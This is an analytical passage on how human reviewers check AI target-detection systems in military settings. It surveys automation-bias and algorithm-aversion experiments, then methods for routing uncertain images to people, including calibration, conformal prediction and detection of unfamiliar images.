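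The formula can also help developers decide where to spend their effort. In an illustration with made-up but realistic figures, Strigini and colleagues cut the software's misses on easy cancers by 90 percent. This lowered the share of all cancers that doctor and software together missed only from 18.9 to 18.7 percent. The same cut on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1 percent. Only one cancer in ten was difficult, but the cut had more effect there because doctors depended much more on the software for those cases.

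The machine and the reviewer can fail together even without a bad record, because some pictures are harder to judge than others. Suppose haze covers half of the non-military objects. The detector wrongly marks 1 percent of the clear ones and 9 percent of the hazy ones, which still averages 5 percent. The reviewer's error rates are 2 and 18 percent, which still average 10. But nine in ten false candidates now come from hazy pictures, where the reviewer is weakest, so 81 get through instead of the 49.5 in the simple calculation. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that this is a general result for backup systems whose chance of failure varies with conditions. The result need not hold if designers deliberately choose methods that fail under different conditions, and such a pair can in theory do better than two independent ones. One way to try this would be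 to give the reviewer a radar image, which haze hardly affects.

There is still reason to hope that people and machines make different mistakes. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that a machine-learning model learns which output is most likely given its training examples. It has no separate knowledge of causes or facts, and it produces an answer even for an input unlike anything in its training data. Its mistakes can therefore look absurd to a person. One language model was told that a surgeon was a boy's father and answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, apparently because its training text contained many versions of a well-known riddle with that answer. A human reviewer would catch that kind of mistake at once. Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that a person who can independently check a model's output must verify it.

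That conclusion is sound, but a person and a machine that think differently can still make the same mistake. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a site resembles hostile sites from earlier wars but has since become a civilian logistics centre. The operator questions the software's recommendation because they know about the change. An operator with only the old file would probably have agreed with the software.

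Measurements from other fields also show a good deal of overlap between human and AI errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In cases where one person and the AI had disagreed, a second person was right 71 percent of the time when the AI was right, but only 47 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. The second person had not seen the AI's answer, so deference can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too.

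*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the errors of people and language models were also positively correlated in forecasting, and that prompting the models to reason differently mostly failed to change this. None of these tasks involved military images, where errors may overlap more or less. But an army that assumes no overlap will overestimate how many errors its human review can remove.

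Even a moderate overlap in errors can cancel the benefit of combining two opinions. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used data on people and models that sorted images into 16 categories. The combination stopped outperforming its better member once the correlation between their errors reached about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical errors. The paper studied rules that merge two answers by confidence, so this threshold does not apply directly to a check in which a person can only accept or reject.

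A test of human review as a gate should measure how often reviewers reject the detector's false alarms. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) similarly separates human accuracy on cases the AI got right from accuracy on cases it got wrong. A reviewer's score on a general set of test images combines the two.

### The time budget

Reviewing the 585 candidates at five minutes each takes one person about 49 hours, or about six eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, which allows little more than a glance at the picture, it takes 3.25 hours.

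A reviewer who insists on spending five minutes on each candidate can check 96 in a shift. If the other 489 pass through a veto gate unexamined, d is about 0.84, and the share of true targets rises only from 15 to 17 percent.

Real workloads may be much larger. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Checking each target once for five minutes would take at least 83 hours of work, plus the time spent on candidates that reviewers rejected. But staff can check fixed sites long before a war begins, so the pace of strikes does not prove that reviews were short.

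The speed at which software produces new candidates is more worrying. According to Katrina Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Spending five minutes checking each of 5,000 targets would take 52 eight-hour shifts a day. Manson also describes an army targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

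*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions, while AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Both can be true, but the time saved on gathering data helps the review only if the army gives some of that time to the reviewers instead of using it all to produce more candidate targets.

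An army can also shorten the queue by raising the detector's threshold. Suppose a higher threshold lowers s to 0.7 and f to 0.01. The detector then produces 70 true candidates and 99 false ones, which take 14 hours to check at five minutes each. After a full review, 66.5 true and 9.9 false candidates pass, so 87 percent of those that pass are real. In this example, a more attentive reviewer could not remove as many false candidates from the half-checked list without adding dozens of hours of work. The higher threshold also loses 19 real targets, which a commander under attack may not accept.

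### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the reviewer's pass rates as fixed, but people change their standards when targets become rare. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that the direction of the change depends on feedback. People who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to become stricter as targets get rarer, which lowers both a and b. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead apply the category more broadly, so b rises. Targeting staff may see what a strike hit but seldom learn whether a rejected candidate was real, so it is hard to predict whether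 they would become stricter or looser. Pass rates from a test in which half of the candidates are real may therefore be too high or too low when real targets are rarer.

The formula also applies the same d to true and false candidates. Reviewers probably approve the most convincing ones with little checking. The formula overstates the harm if those are mostly true, and understates it if many of them come from a bad record that looks convincing to everybody.

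The formula also leaves out anything the detector missed, such as the ten unmarked military objects in the example or a family beside a real target. It counts candidates rather than people, so an empty lorry and a full apartment block each count as one false alarm.

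## How often reviewers follow a wrong machine

Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how often reviewers accept candidates without judging them independently. Researchers ask people to identify something, show them a machine's answer, and count how often they adopt that answer when it is wrong. Some also measure algorithm aversion, the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

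In the main experiments, people gave up their own answer for the machine's in under a tenth to two thirds of the cases counted. The range is wide mainly because only some participants could check the machine's answer, but also because the researchers counted different things.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, from features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The last five were harder because the researchers hid more of the aircraft.

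After most answers, the participant received advice. The researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was right. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Because the advice was random and there were two options, it contradicted participants about half the time. If they rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed a contradicted answer about 40 percent of the time. A tested human analyst persuaded people slightly more often than a tested algorithm, but among advisers still in training, the algorithm persuaded people more often.

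The paper's main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. They had a 25 percent chance of switching, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

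However, a switching rate doesn't show whether people were right to switch. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a trained adviser. The fall at the end of the curve could mean that people who know AI well are better judges of its advice, or only that they change their minds less. The sample also had few real experts, since only 25 of 9,016 people answered both of the quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

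Horowitz and Kahn defend using ordinary adults by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of work, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. A later experiment with the same aircraft gives some reason to expect that they would.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets were right in 77 percent of the practice rounds and the comparison group in 52 percent.

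In the paper's tables, cadets changed 14 percent of their answers after advice and the public group changed 23 percent, but the text gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 percent. Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The text's separate rates for AI and human advisers add up to roughly the rates in the tables, so the researchers probably divided the switches for each kind of adviser by all the rounds with advice, which would halve each rate. The rates in the tables are therefore the ones to compare with the 23 percent in the full survey. By either measure, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

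A better test of automation bias is how often people switched to the AI's wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues measured this only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and the public group in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). But these totals include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

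Even 8.3 percent understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because some cadets had already made the same mistake and had no correct answer to abandon. If their first answers were as accurate as they were in practice, cadets abandoned about 11 percent of their correct answers after wrong advice. This estimate is rough because it rests on those 20 rounds.

Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training, which includes courses on working with AI, explains the cadets' results. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and attended an American academy, while the public group came from nine countries. The public survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In the adjusted analysis, a person's background in AI had no significant effect, which fits poorly with the curve from the larger survey.

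Cadets responded more to how the adviser was described. By the measure used in the text, they switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was supposedly still in training, while the public group switched at almost the same rate for both. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, which it would be if the descriptions were accurate. In this experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer with the same habit would depend on the test report being accurate.

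### Two simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates. In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. They saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings, each shown for about two thirds of a second and marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried.

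The robot then gave its own opinion. The student answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had programmed the robot to contradict the student in half of the 12 rounds, whoever was right. To make the task feel serious, they had shown the students pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike.

Students reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications when the robot contradicted them. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but only 53.8 percent of their final answers were right after a contradiction. They kept nearly every answer the robot confirmed, so accuracy across all rounds fell about half as much, by roughly nine percentage points.

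The second experiment, with 423 American adults online, had similar results. Participants reversed 67.3 percent of the answers that the robot contradicted, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. It made very little difference whether the robot looked and spoke like a person. Participants reversed 68 percent of those answers for the humanoid and 65 percent for a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box. A label on a targeting screen may therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking robot.

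Holbrook and colleagues write that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". They chose it to make people uncertain about a grave decision. Nothing about the buildings in the pictures showed who was inside, and the only clue was a symbol that had already disappeared. An analyst with drone footage, by contrast, can zoom in, replay it or compare it with last week's.

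By the strict definition, this is arguably not automation bias, because the participants never learned which answers were correct and so saw no evidence that the robot was wrong. In the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so deferring to it was reasonable from their point of view. They might have suspected a partner that contradicted them half the time, but that pattern is hard to notice over 12 rounds.

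The experiments are more informative about reviewers who can't check the software's answer. A commander who receives coordinates and a description, but no video, has as little to check it against as these participants had. People were also more likely to give way when they were less sure of their own answers. In the first experiment, students had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average for the answers they reversed, compared with 66 for the ones they kept.

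In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), people chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect on their choices in fairly simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes. This is reassuring about easy images, but an army needs the software's help most with difficult ones.

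### Mistakes that outlast the machine

In both the aircraft and the drone experiments, people gave their own answer before they learned the machine's. But an analyst using the Maven Smart System sees the yellow box and the picture together. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this second arrangement with an invented medical task. Participants looked at squares of dark and light dots, which stood for tissue samples, and decided which colour was more common. A majority of one colour meant that the patient had a fictional disease.

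Some participants also saw a label from a supposed AI, "positive" or "negative", above each sample. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of colours. The researchers showed participants at least ten correct labels before any wrong ones.

In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two further experiments, each with almost 200 people online, added a second phase. The table shows how often participants misjudged the 40/60 samples in each phase.

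| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI at first | 35% with AI | 18% without AI |
| Second experiment, never any AI | 6% without AI | 5% without AI |
| Third experiment, AI at first | 37% with AI | 33% without AI |
| Third experiment, AI later | 7% without AI | 37% with AI |

The low error rates without AI show that the samples weren't hard. By the review formula, the assisted group in the second experiment behaved as if it had accepted about 31 percent of the labels without judging them. Its mistakes became more frequent as the phase went on, which could reflect tiredness or growing trust.

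People kept making the AI's mistakes after its help was withdrawn. In the second experiment they still misjudged 18 percent of the samples, more than three times the rate of people who had never had its help. They also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of light and dark dots in the direction of the AI's error. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start paying close attention again, or that they may have learned a wrong rule from the labels. The third experiment fits the second explanation better, because the error rate there hardly fell.

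Experience with the task and awareness of the AI's mistakes did little to stop people from following it when it was wrong. Participants who had first done the task well without the AI made as many mistakes once they started using it as those who had used it from the start. In the third experiment, 81 percent of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many still followed it.

The participants were novices who had learned the task a few minutes earlier, and nobody told them when they were wrong. A trained analyst who knows what a rocket launcher looks like should be harder to mislead. But an analyst who learns to recognise a new type of vehicle mainly from the software's labels is in much the same position as these participants. If that analyst later acts as an independent second reviewer, with the labels switched off, they may repeat the software's mistakes.

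According to the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, flight crews given incorrect automated cues followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less with each other before deciding. If targeting teams behave the same way, adding another person to the team will help less than it should.

### Meeting the machine halfway

Many decisions in targeting involve a number, such as an estimate of civilian deaths, and a person who disagrees with a number can compromise. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to estimate how much of a moving pattern was blue and how much was orange. Participants gave an estimate, saw a recommendation from the computer, gave a second estimate, and then learned the true answer. The researchers measured the influence of the recommendation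 like this:

Weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the recommendation, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. The researchers made the recommendations good at first, then poor, then good again.

| Phase | Average error of first estimate | Average error of recommendation | Average error of second estimate | Weight of advice |
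|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Poor advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Good advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

(Errors are in percentage points.)

People clearly responded to the quality of the advice, but they adjusted too little in both directions. They gave it a third of the weight when it was much worse than their own estimates, and only about half when it was much better. After the poor phase, they never fully trusted the computer again. Their second estimates were therefore worse in the last phase than in the first phase, even though their first estimates had improved.

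Most participants did not become more suspicious of a recommendation when it was far from their own estimate. In the first phase, simple averaging best described 63 of the 89 participants, meaning that they moved a fixed share of the way towards the recommendation however far it was from their estimate. Participants still moved halfway towards the first poor recommendation, before any feedback had shown that it was poor.

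Suppose an officer expects a strike to kill ten civilians and the software predicts two deaths. An officer who gives both estimates equal weight settles on six. If strikes with eight or more expected deaths need approval from a higher level, this one no longer does, even though the officer never accepted the software's figure. The officer might do better to ask why the estimates are so far apart, since the software may have missed a family in the building.

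Averaging two estimates often helps when their errors are unrelated. Even in the phase with poor advice, second estimates were slightly more accurate than first ones. But participants could lower the weight they gave the advice because they saw the true answer each time. Targeting staff rarely find out how many people were in a building, so they may keep giving the same weight to software that has become worse.

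### Rejecting a machine that is right

Both kinds of error have caused accidents. Horowitz and Kahn recount that in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, which killed three people, an automated aid made an error and the usual practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

The standard example of the opposite error is from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The US Navy's investigation, however, reported that the system's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members said it was descending towards them. On that account, the crew misread or overlooked correct information rather than distrusting a recommendation.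 In both accounts, the crew was less reliable than the system, and requiring a human to decide would not have saved the airliner.

Experiments have produced conflicting estimates of how common aversion is. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But that figure probably overstates aversion. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so people who had already given the right answer seem to count as rejecting it. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the 45 percent figure would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. Most of them had probably agreed with the AI from the start.

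The strongest evidence for aversion comes from military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 members of the Israeli military decided on strikes using a replica of a real targeting system's interface. The abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high.

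*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky, a legal scholar, ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, which is more relevant to explanations than to review itself. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars who assume, without testing the assumption, that reviewers will approve whatever the machine recommends.

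That is a fair criticism, and this study's participants were the most relevant of any experiment here. But the study compares trust in software with trust in people, and doesn't establish how often participants approved a bad target. Suppose they approved 80 percent of strikes proposed by officers and 70 percent of those proposed by software. That would count as aversion to software even if half of the software's proposals were wrong. A participant in an experiment also has no queue of other candidate targets and no superior waiting for an answer. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

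Distrust has a drawback too, since it can slow the approval of targets, as Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* notes in describing a survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Such surveys are useful for learning what officers think of AI, but they can't replace experiments. Love and colleagues cite several studies in which people's stated trust in a machine differed considerably from how much they relied on it.

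### Training, stakes and time pressure

The cadets' results are the best sign that military training might reduce automation bias, although nobody has compared otherwise similar officers with and without such training. In the experiments with dots and tissue samples, practising the task alone did not protect people from the AI's errors later, but seeing the true answer after every estimate made people rely less on a poor adviser. Reviewers may therefore need to practise with a machine that is sometimes wrong, and to find out when it is.

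Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people followed wrong advice more often when it came from automation that was consistently very accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. An army that improves its detector will have fewer false alarms to catch, but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

Training can't help much if a unit's procedures require people to trust the software more than they should. Kahn and colleagues note that the fault then lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures. An experiment on individuals would not detect this problem.

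High stakes seem to make people more cautious about killing but not about machines in general. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that children could die, and most still deferred to the robot when it contradicted them. But they were less willing to defer when they had first identified the people in the building as civilians. The Israeli participants were likewise most reluctant to rely on software when many civilians might die.

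This caution helps only if the reviewer knows that civilians are there. If the detector has missed them, the reviewer may not know. A reviewer at an approval gate also starts from the machine's classification of the object as a target, and may never have thought it was civilian.

The evidence on time pressure is limited. In the aircraft survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time available and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone is unclear. None of these experiments compares reviewers who have 72 seconds with reviewers who have five minutes. In the drone experiments, participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but most still deferred to the robot because there was nothing more to find in the picture.

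## Sending uncertain images to a person

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each candidate soon falls behind. One remedy is abstention, in which the model labels the images it is confident about and passes the rest to a person unlabelled. This works only if the model has low confidence when it is wrong, because a mistake made with high confidence skips the extra check.

### What a confidence score means

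An image classifier first produces one raw number for each label on its list. A formula called softmax then raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the scores are positive and add up to 100 percent. The formula doesn't ensure that the scores match how often the model is right, although they look like probabilities. The scores add up to 100 percent even when the object isn't on the list, as with the whaling boat.

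A model is calibrated if its scores match its record. Of the labels to which it gives 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be right. To measure this, researchers sort labelled test images into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct labels:

Calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of images in the group × gap between average score and share correct)

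Suppose a model labels 1,000 images. It gives 600 of them confidence scores of about 95 percent, but only 85 percent of those labels are right. It gives the other 400 scores of about 60 percent, and 65 percent of those labels are right. Weighting each gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the images gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

Engineers usually correct an overconfident model with temperature scaling, which divides all its raw scores by one constant before the softmax step. This doesn't change which label ranks first, but a constant above 1 brings the scores closer together and makes the model less confident. Engineers choose the constant that fits best on held-out images.

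Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a calibrated model can still be useless for sorting images. In the earlier worked example, 15 percent of the candidates were real targets. A model that scored every candidate at 15 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help a reviewer decide where to look.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest rule for abstention is to send an image to a person when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces this approach to work that Chow published in 1970. The best threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with an extra review. If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as a review and the reviewer is always right, the best policy is to send every image with more than a 5 percent chance of a wrong label. This calculation works only if the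 model's confidence scores are calibrated.

Raising the threshold lowers the share of images that the model labels, which researchers call coverage, and should also lower the error rate among those images. Suppose a model would mislabel 100 of 1,000 images, and 70 of those mistakes are among the 200 images with the lowest scores. Sending those 200 to a person leaves 30 mistakes in the other 800, an error rate of just under 4 percent. If the scores had nothing to do with correctness, the 200 would contain only about 20 of the mistakes, and the error rate would stay at about 10 percent however many images went to a person.

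A targeting system needs a second threshold above the one that keeps weak detections off the screen. Detections between the two thresholds go to an analyst, and those above the higher threshold do not.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of plausible ones and guarantees how often the list will contain the right answer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version. With 999 images and an error target of 5 percent, it works like this:

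1. Hold out 999 labelled images that the model has not seen in training.
2. Run the model on each one and subtract the score it gives to the true label from 1. If the true label gets 90 percent, the misfit is 0.10. If it gets 3 percent, the misfit is 0.97.
3. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − error target), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out images. Here that is 1,000 × 0.95, so the cut-off is the 950th smallest.
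4. For a new image, list every label whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.93, the list contains every label with a score of at least 7 percent.

The list then has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true label, if the new image comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. In that case, the misfit of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the 999 held-out ones, and 950 of those places are within the cut-off. This is true even for a poor model, although its lists will be longer.

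An army could let an image proceed if its list has one label and send it to an analyst if the list has several labels or none. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the method to object detectors, giving each box a range for its position as well as a list of labels.

However, the 95 percent is an average over all images, and the images that skip the analyst may have a higher error rate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get a single label and 400 get several. If all the longer lists include the correct label, the 50 permitted errors are all among the 600, an error rate of 8.3 percent.

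The average can also hide errors on rare objects, as *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) explains. If ambulances make up 1 percent of the images, the system can leave "ambulance" off the list every time and still meet a 5 percent error target. Engineers can set a separate cut-off for each label, but they then need enough held-out images of ambulances.

The guarantee is also an average over the possible choices of held-out images, so a particular system may do worse than its target. According to *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), a considerable proportion of systems miss their target when only 100 held-out images are available.

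In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) tested the method on drone pictures of seven kinds of scene, such as floods and traffic collisions. With 261 held-out images and a 10 percent error target, the lists contained the correct label about 90 percent of the time and averaged fewer than two labels. In the worst of 50 trials with one of the models, the lists contained the correct label 83 percent of the time. Each trial had only 112 test images, so part of that variation is due to chance.

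### When the new images are different

When an army moves to a new region or the season changes, the condition that new images resemble the held-out ones no longer holds. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, used satellite images of 62 kinds of site from around the world. Lists calibrated on a region with plenty of data, such as the Americas, contained the correct label far less often than guaranteed when used in other regions. Yang and Jin fix this by including a label if it would pass in any region that has labelled images. This restores the guarantee for those regions and mixtures of them, but not for a region with no labelled images.

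Such remedies can also leave people with many images to review. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) used the same image collection to test another method designed for regional differences. The method reached 88.6 percent coverage against a target of 90 percent, but its typical list had about seven labels. If only images with a single label could skip review, people would have to review more than half of the images.

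A change in the mix of objects is enough to break the guarantee, even if each type looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated this with tissue images, and moving a vehicle detector from the front line to a city could break its guarantee in the same way. In the medical test, recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new source restored the guarantee, but a unit that has just arrived somewhere is unlikely to have that many labelled images of the area.

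Bad weather and worn sensors can make a model less accurate and its confidence scores less reliable. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on four collections of overhead pictures, to which they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The models had to name the type of scene or land use. They averaged 84 percent accuracy on clean images.

| Added damage | Accuracy at the middle level | Accuracy at the heaviest level |
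|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. Calibration error averaged about 4 percentage points on clean images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 32 to 82 points across models. Models pre-trained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident than those pre-trained on ordinary photographs, although the two groups were about equally well calibrated on clean images.

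Lehmann and colleagues then removed the 10 percent of images on which each model was least confident. This improved accuracy on the remaining images when they were clean, but the benefit shrank towards zero as the damage got worse. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, made almost no difference under cloud. A more complex final layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it tripled the calibration error on clean images.

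At the heaviest level, cloud covered the whole picture. An analyst might not have recognised much either, but would have known that the ground was hidden. The experiment used artificially damaged images of scenes rather than vehicles, and it retrained only the last part of each model, so the exact figures may not carry over to a military detector. The failure of abstention is still worrying because it occurred with three different kinds of damage.

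Models that identify vehicles in radar images can be much less accurate on unfamiliar terrain. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes a model trained to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil. The model correctly identified the vehicle in 96.8 percent of held-out images from those two scenes, but in only 22.8 percent of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. One reason is that it had learned the surroundings as well as the vehicles. When Shaya blanked out everything except a square around each vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent.

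Models can take the same shortcut on a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which good models score about 99 percent. A model trained on these images with the vehicles blanked out still identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise a tank somewhere else.

Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. It averaged 57 percent when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. In another test, the model had seen 30 vehicle types at the test angle and ten others only at an angle 45 degrees away. It named those ten correctly 9 percent of the time, and nearly 90 percent of the time it gave the name of one of the other 30. It did much better on the 30, so an operator could easily conclude that it worked well at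 that angle.

Shaya calls these misidentifications confident but doesn't report the confidence scores, so it's unclear how many a threshold would have caught. The paper suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever the nearest reference image of a possible vehicle comes from a very different angle, which requires no confidence score. Operators usually know the angle, so this rule would be easy to apply, although Shaya has not tested it.

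### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another approach is to check separately whether an image resembles the training data, whatever label the model gives it. Some of these checks use the model's output scores, while others measure how far the image is from the training images in the model's internal representation.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained models on one collection of aerial pictures and tested them on another. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 percent. They also tested six methods for identifying which collection a picture came from. Given one picture from each, the methods would tell which was which 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When set to recognise 95 percent of the pictures from one collection, they wrongly assigned 83 to 88 percent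 of the other collection to it. A unit using such a check would either review nearly everything or let most unfamiliar pictures through.

Methods that compared a batch of 16 to 64 pictures with the training data generally did better, and one was reliable even with 16. A batch can show that conditions have changed, but not which picture the model has mislabelled. If it shows a change, the unit could send every candidate to an analyst until engineers have tested the model in the new conditions. However, the system has to collect the batch first, which delays the warning.

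The hardest case is an unfamiliar object that closely resembles a familiar one, such as a civilian crane lorry that looks like a rocket launcher. In tests that included pictures of aircraft types, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that many existing methods accept such objects as familiar ones with high confidence. More powerful image models sometimes made the problem worse. The paper's method substantially reduced these errors by requiring evidence specific to the predicted label rather than just a high score.

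Results for one set of unknown objects may not hold for another. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) trained a network on five of the ten military vehicles in the standard radar dataset and treated others as unknown. The scores separated known from unknown vehicles better for some choices of unknown vehicles than for others. An army can't choose which unfamiliar vehicles turn up, so one good test result is weak evidence that the scores will work in the field.

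### Learning when to defer

All these methods are based only on the model, but sending an image to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the model to label it correctly. If the model has a 70 percent chance of labelling a blurred radar image correctly and the analyst has a 60 percent chance, sending the image to the analyst makes a correct label less likely. With a clear photograph of an unusual vehicle, the model's chance might still be 70 percent but the analyst's 95 percent, so review would help.

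*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes "learning to defer", in which engineers train the classifier together with a second component that decides whether the classifier or a person labels each image. The training uses data on human accuracy and the cost of a review, so the system can learn not to send a person some images that the classifier often mislabels, because people mislabel them even more often.

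The method needs many training images that every expert has labelled, and retraining when the experts change. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, try to avoid this with conformal prediction. Their system lists the plausible labels for an image and sends it to the expert who is best at telling them apart. In tests on small everyday photographs and pictures of skin lesions, it needed up to 91 percent fewer labels from each expert.

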